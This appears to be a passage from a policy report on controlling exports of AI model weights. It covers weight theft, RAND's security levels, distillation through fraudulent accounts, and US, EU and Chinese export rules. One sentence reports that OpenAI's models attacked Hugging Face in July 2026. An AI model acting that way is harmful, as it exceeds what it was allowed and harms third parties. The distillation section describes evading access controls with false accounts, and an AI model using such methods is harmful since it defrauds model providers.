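In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced. None of the counts was for an export violation. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge found no indication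 that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was appealing the conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

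That month the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The department acted under a 2023 law on stolen trade secrets. It had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). These sanctions can make stolen technology less profitable, but they came three and a half years after Ding's last known upload of 2023.

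Export law might have helped prevent the theft if the files had contained controlled technology. Under the deemed-export rule, Google could have needed a license to show them to a Chinese national without US permanent residency. But 4E091 waived that requirement for permanent employees of American companies, so the control would not have kept an employee like Ding away from model weights.

After the theft, prosecutors bringing an export charge would not have needed to prove any benefit to China's government, as they would for espionage. An export charge also carries a maximum prison term of 20 years, twice that for a count of trade-secret theft. But prosecutors would have had to show that the files were controlled and that Ding willfully exported them or tried to. Uploading them to a personal account would not by itself prove a willful export or an attempt at one.

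### How well developers protect weights

Ding uploaded files for 11 months while working at one of the world's largest technology companies. A company holding valuable weights also has to defend them against outsiders, some of whom have far more resources than one employee.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, is a common starting point for judging these defenses. It identifies 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights, including stealing passwords, bribing employees and tampering with hardware. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attack a developer at that level could probably stop.

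| Security level | Attack that the developer can probably stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker's opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | An attack by a criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
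| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outside teams to test the defenses. It considered level 5 out of reach for now and expected developers to need government help to achieve it.

The table resembles the one cryptographers drew up in 1996 to match key lengths to attackers' budgets. The cryptographers could calculate how long an attack would take, whereas assigning a security level means judging a whole organization, and a single careless supplier can make that judgment wrong.

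Export controls on weights are aimed largely at foreign governments, so levels 4 and 5 matter most. Companies keep the details of their defenses secret, partly for good reason, so it is hard to say what level each had reached in 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put in place more than 100 security controls for its newest model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. It did not claim that these would stop the most capable states. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows that a leading developer could fail to contain activity on its own systems, although it was not a theft of weights.

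### Logs, reports and audits

An access log can record which account opened a weights file, when, and how much data left the system. It is useful only if someone reads it, and an intruder with enough privileges may be able to alter it. Companies can reduce that risk by copying the log to a system that the same administrators don't control. The EAR also require exporters to keep records for five years, so BIS can inspect the paperwork for an authorized transfer years after it happens.

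Congress could require more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would require large AI developers to publish a plan that includes how they protect unpublished weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans, and each company would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was following its plan. The plans would also have to cover how the company identifies and responds to a "critical safety incident", a term that includes both theft of weights and unauthorized access to them.

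These duties would apply wherever the company kept its weights. However, the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it. The theft of their weights would therefore not count as a critical safety incident under the bill, even if the models were among the most capable available.

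### Gaining abilities without the file

A rival can distill a model using only ordinary accounts, without getting past the defenses around the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

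That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A developer therefore has to find connections between accounts, such as similar questions sent at coordinated times. These connections can be good evidence that one organization controls many accounts. They are weaker evidence of what it did with the answers, since companies also send many similar questions when testing a model or processing documents.

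Kratsios's disputed accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3 is harder to assess. Even proof that Moonshot had collected many answers from Fable would not show how much of K3's ability came from them.

DeepSeek's published research on its own models gives a better idea of how much distillation can transfer. In January 2025, the company trained a smaller open model on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with its reasoning model, R1. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. Distillation therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap between that result and R1's.

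That experiment probably makes distillation look more effective than it would be on a competitor's model. DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, whereas companies often hide or summarize the reasoning of closed models. The test also covered only mathematics, and the smaller model was already capable before the extra training. Still, a rival can gain a valuable skill without acquiring all of the original model's abilities.

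A license requirement for weights does not cover distillation, because the weights stay where they are. A control on foreign access, like the one in June, would prohibit it. But Anthropic already refused to sell access to Claude in China, and the distillers used false accounts to get around that. A legal ban would not give Anthropic a better way to find them, and it would give them another reason to hide.

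### A bill against distillation

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would punish distillers without treating a model's answers as exports. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on April 15. It defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed American model's capabilities without authorization to build or improve another model. The person asking the questions must also do at least one of the following:

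1. Get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. Use false or unauthorized credentials.
3. Break terms of service that specifically forbid using the answers to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of questions, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match between the questions and another model's development schedule. The definition excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, so a company's terms of service would help determine whether foreign researchers faced government sanctions. The company could change those terms at any time.

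The State Department would have 180 days after the law passed to determine which foreign organizations had carried out such attacks or supplied accounts for them. It would publish a list of attackers, and BIS and other agencies would vote on whether to add newly identified offenders to the Entity List. The President could also freeze offenders' property in the United States. Developers could report attacks confidentially through a new channel but would not have to.

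The bill would probably help most with detection. One company may see only part of a campaign that uses several American models, and a shared channel could help officials connect the parts. The penalties would matter to an organization with American investors, suppliers or customers, but they would have little effect on one without those ties and could not remove the abilities it had already gained.

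### What a license requirement adds

The table compares what an export license requirement for weights could do about different breaches.

| Breach | Before it happens | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends weights to an unapproved foreign customer | BIS can refuse permission or set security conditions | BIS can penalize the developer, using its records |
| An approved foreign recipient passes on a copy | Security conditions and audits make this riskier | BIS can withdraw permission and try to penalize the recipient |
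| An employee takes a copy abroad | Little, if the employee may already use the weights | Prosecutors have an extra charge |
| A foreign intelligence agency steals the weights | Almost nothing | Prosecutors can charge hackers they will probably never arrest |
| A rival distills the model | Nothing | Nothing, because no weights have moved |

The requirement is most useful when the people holding the weights want to obey the law. BIS can then require background checks, audits and limits on outgoing data as conditions for storing weights abroad, and these may also stop a thief. But a developer that keeps its weights in the United States is not exporting them, so those conditions would not protect its American servers. A domestic security rule would cover those servers more directly. If a thief posted the weights online, BIS could not recall the copies, just as the government could not recall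 PGP.

Supporters of a license requirement can reply that it can be worthwhile without catching thieves. A lawful company that risks a large penalty has a reason to check its customers and limit access, even if BIS would probably never discover a particular transfer. Kessler reported that penalties in BIS cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this increase makes effective compliance programs more important.

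Some evidence suggests that companies respond to pressure. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported the company's changes on November 30, the week Jensen Huang, newly reinstated as chief executive, was due to testify before Congress. The Megaspeed scandal makes it hard to tell how much the fear of penalties contributed to the changes. Companies also need to know what the rules require, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) found that Commerce was engaging less with industry as it emphasized enforcement more.

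The penalties fit sales better than security failures. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Peters, who leads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress this was too low to deter violations. If a developer broke a security condition and someone stole its weights, there might be no sale value to double. BIS could charge several violations or restrict the company's exports. But a single $374,000 penalty would be less than 0.04 percent of the $1 billion that a company must spend on AI over three years to count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

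## Getting other countries to draw the same line

American penalties do little to a foreign company that lawfully sells the same item under its own country's rules. The United States can ask other governments to control the item too, and for dual-use technology it normally does so through the Wassenaar Arrangement. But its members decide by consensus, and since 2022 Russia has blocked several additions to the Wassenaar control lists. The United States and its allies have responded by adopting matching controls outside the arrangement. China, which is not a member, proposed its own controls on AI models in October 2026.

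### From a proposal to a law

A new Wassenaar entry begins as a proposal from one or more of the 42 members. Technical specialists from the member governments review the wording in the Experts Group and often change it. If no member objects, the annual plenary approves the entry, usually in December. Each government then has to write it into its own rules.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members publish new lists quickly. Their 2025 plenary ended on December 4, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The revised lists came out the next day, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter Issue 61* (2026).

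Putting the changes into national law takes much longer. In the EU, the European Commission drafts a regulation updating the common dual-use list, and the Council and the Parliament then have two months to object, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission’s delegated Regulation updating Annex I*. The table follows a change, assuming a member proposed it in March 2024. The EU dates come from the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

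| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A member submits the proposal | March 2024 | |
| The plenary approves it | December 2024 | 9 months |
| The European Commission adopts the new EU list | September 8, 2025 | 18 months |
| The new EU list takes effect | November 15, 2025 | 20 months |

The following year's EU update took effect on November 20, 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*, so this schedule seems typical. But the United States took more than eight years to put the 2013 entries on intrusion software into force.

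If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold on model weights would be about 20 times too high after 20 months.

### What Russia can block

Any Wassenaar member, including Russia, can veto a change to the lists. The governments that designed the arrangement in the early 1990s wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many of the same governments have tried to deny Russia that technology, so it has little reason to help them.

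A Russian veto has kept the members from agreeing on several additions, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. They still make incremental updates, and the plenary chair described the lists in 2025 as "updated and improved". The members still seem able to reach consensus on adjusting many existing entries, but they have failed to do so on some of the new technologies that Western governments most wanted to add.

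In 2024, American and European officials discussed either excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". WorldECR (2024), a trade-control journal, cites an analysis in which the think tank CSIS also criticized the arrangement for holding only one plenary a year. Excluding Russia would be difficult under the arrangement's consensus rule, because Russia could presumably block the decision.

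The 2018 act's section on emerging technologies requires the State Department to propose newly identified technologies to the relevant international group. If the group has not listed a technology within three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security justifies keeping the American control.

### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* added entries for quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printing. Several other countries had already announced or adopted similar controls on quantum computing and chipmaking. No treaty required them to. Each government changed its own list after informal talks, and the lists ended up with similar technical limits.

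The rule gave other governments a reason to adopt the same controls. Under a new license exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), exporters don't need an individual license to send the newly listed items to countries with equivalent controls. BIS keeps a table showing which items can go to which countries. If a government copies the American control on quantum computers, its laboratories can buy American quantum computers with less delay.

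Only a few countries qualified at first, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024). ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* describes them as close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan.

The code for quantum computers, 4A906, still contains the 9 that marks a US-only control, although several allies now have an equivalent.

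Allies have continued to coordinate since then, mainly on chipmaking equipment. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from the Shenzhen trade-promotion center 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported in August that this equipment was a focus of BIS's work with allies. Another issue that month reported stricter Japanese export controls on it.

### The EU's 500 series

Until 2025, the EU's common list followed what the international groups had agreed. The November 2025 update added a "500 series" of items that at least one group had failed to agree on but that EU members supported. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that this had never happened before.

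Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* lists the categories, which include quantum technology, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing, heat-resistant coatings and 3D printing, but not AI models. The list gives outsiders a rough idea of which proposals failed. Britain planned to adopt similar controls.

The Commission argued that uniform controls would be more effective and transparent and would treat companies in different countries equally, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. Without a common control list entry, an exporter might need a license in one member state but not in a neighboring one.

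EU member states can still act alone. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a state require a license for an unlisted item, or ban its export, for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 10 lets other member states apply that state's list entry to their own exporters in some cases. France could therefore list model weights without waiting for Wassenaar or the EU to do so, and Germany could then require a license for an export that raised the same concern.

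Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items. An exporter needs a license if officials warn that an item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter who learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a license. But the regulation defines these items as specially designed for covert surveillance of people. A program built to identify dissidents from intercepted messages could qualify, while a general-purpose language model that can do the same job probably would not.

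### China's catalogue

China has a list of dual-use items, much like the American one, and a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a license or not at all. The catalogue is based mainly on foreign trade law, and China can use it to protect a technology simply because it is commercially valuable.

China's export control list first became important for AI in August 2020, when the government added technology for recommending content to individual users based on data analysis. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The short new entry didn't name ByteDance, but it meant the company would need Beijing's permission to include its recommendation algorithm, its most valuable software, in a sale.

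JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, reports in *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025) that the catalogue's fourth revision came in July 2025. On October 16, 2026, China proposed a much larger revision, with 40 additions, 23 of them AI technologies. Its commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), explained that it wanted to keep AI under control and prevent misuse while supporting open-source development.

Under the proposed entry for large models, a model would need a license if it met any one of three thresholds. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, lists them as 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters (weights), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The government also wants to restrict models trained on national data it classes as "important", and to ban the export of those trained on "core" data, whatever their size.

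| | US entry 4E091 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking |
| Training data | Counted only through the operations it took | Can restrict or ban a model of any size |
| Weights already public | Outside the entry | Outside the catalogue |
| New open release | No license | Automatic license |
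| Hosted use from abroad | Not covered | Not covered |

The two rival governments thus set the same threshold for operations, although BIS removed its entry a month after China published the draft. China's other two thresholds address some of the weaknesses of counting operations. Officials could check the number of parameters more easily than the number of operations, but a developer could stay just under the limit of 2 trillion parameters.

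The ranking works like the proposal to tie American computer thresholds to a place on the Top500. It would cover an efficiently trained model and adjust as the technology advances, without a new rule. But a model could drop out of the top ten because foreign companies had released better ones, without becoming any less dangerous. This suits a government that wants to protect its best technology more than one that wants to withhold a particular ability. The ministry has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

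The thresholds for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are more detailed. 荣 reports that one covers planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of the steps. Another covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once. These limits describe abilities directly, but a score of 90 percent means little unless officials and companies use the same test.

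### What Chinese companies could still do

The draft is milder than some earlier reports suggested. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would still let Chinese companies serve foreign users through apps and websites. They would need a license to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. The ministry would grant the license automatically in lower-risk cases, such as a company's own cloud abroad.

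荣 applies the thresholds to current models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The exclusion for public technology would not apply to ERNIE 5.0, the only closed model of the three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would qualify through its ranking, but DeepSeek has already published the weights.

A developer of a new open model would get a license automatically, but the process would notify officials of the release, which the American rules do not require. Officials could probably turn this into a real control by ending automatic approval, without writing a new definition. For now they seem to be letting releases through. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported a week after the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open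 releases and foreign licensing. The source has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and two approvals in the first week are weak evidence about later ones.

Registration became compulsory on the day of the announcement and remains so until the final catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses it for foreign use, or when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity. Comments on the draft closed on November 15.

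The rule on changes of control would cover deals like the sale of Manus, an AI agent whose developers moved their headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in mid-2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese officials began investigating within two weeks, prohibited the purchase in April 2026 under investment-security rules, and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. 荣 says the case pushed the government toward formal export rules for AI.

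American export law has no close equivalent, because buying a company is not in itself an export. The Manus case also shows that engineers can move abroad before their technology is on any list. China could still stop the sale, partly because the company's founders and investors had continuing ties to the country.

No major government appears to have an entry in force for the weights of general-purpose models. If China adopts its draft, it will be the first to have one since the United States removed 4E091.

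### Foreign availability as a legal test

An American exporter who thinks a control is pointless can ask BIS for a formal finding of foreign availability. For items controlled for national security reasons, Part 768 of the EAR requires that a comparable item actually be available to the country in question from a source outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

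Even after officials find that a product is available abroad, the President can keep the control in place on national security grounds while trying to persuade the foreign supplier's government to adopt a similar one. Officials can also exempt a product from this availability test, as President Clinton did with encryption, or leave the test unused, as GAO found with computers.

BIS relies on companies for much of the evidence, and the companies best placed to provide it usually want the control removed. In February 2026 the Commerce Department asked companies about products available from other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Business Input on Export List Reviews and Data* (2026).

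The test works differently for chips and for weights. Huawei may make a chip comparable to one of Nvidia's, but if it can make only a few, BIS can reasonably find that the quantity is insufficient. Once a Chinese company has published a model, copies are plentiful, and the only question is whether the model is comparable. Because open models are only months behind, a new American model might have no foreign equivalent when a company applies but have one before BIS finishes its assessment.

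Entry 4E091 partly avoided this delay because its comparison with the best open model required no formal finding and applied no matter which country the open model came from.

### How far American rules can reach

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States extend a control abroad without another government's agreement. It works best where foreign manufacturers need American technology and would lose a great deal if BIS cut them off.

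American control over models trained abroad is much weaker when developers can find substitutes for chips under American export controls. A rule that covers models trained on chips subject to the Export Administration Regulations would not apply to a model trained on other chips, and each American restriction gives developers another reason to switch. American officials also can't search a foreign data center without the local government's help.

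Foreign governments may resist as well. China has a regulation against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction. The Shenzhen bulletin reported that China's justice ministry used the regulation in August 2026 against an EU investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Obeying an American order could expose a company with Chinese operations to penalties in China.

The rule can be useful in bargaining. In December 2024, BIS extended American jurisdiction over some foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other partners, several of which had controls of their own. An allied government may prefer writing its own controls to having American officials decide which of its companies' exports need a license.

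### Acting alone

Supporters of acting first can point to the quantum and chip controls. The EU's common list caught up with the American one 14 months after the September 2024 rule, and Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual-use list* describes the update as bringing the EU closer to controls the United States already had. If everyone had waited for Wassenaar, Russia could have delayed the controls indefinitely. A published American entry also gives other governments a tested text to copy.

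This example is weaker evidence for acting entirely alone than it looks. Several countries had controlled exports of quantum computers before the United States did, and BIS presented its rule as consistent with theirs. Companies in the participating countries also made much of the equipment, so these allies could restrict a large share of the supply without Russia.

When an important supplier stays outside an export control, buyers tend to turn to it. German banks bought stronger encryption from Brokat when American firms could not easily export it, and Chinese cloud companies turned to Huawei after the chip controls. The first country to impose controls loses sales immediately and may wait years for others to follow. Its developers may also move, as Manus's did, although there is no direct evidence that export controls caused that move.

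China is the most important supplier of AI models outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. A Wassenaar entry for model weights would not bind Chinese companies, even if Russia agreed to it.

China's draft would do little to keep Chinese open models from foreign users, because it would leave existing ones alone and grant automatic licenses for new ones. It would also favor members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, much as License Exception IEC favors America's partners. China and the United States may end up with similar thresholds that each uses to protect its technology from the other.

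China and the United States share some interests. The Chinese ministry warned that terrorists and other non-state groups could misuse AI that writes malicious code, and American officials have expressed similar fears. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. An agreement to withhold a few especially dangerous abilities from such groups would require less of either country than a shared list covering all advanced models. But it would have to cover open releases, which China's draft is designed to encourage.
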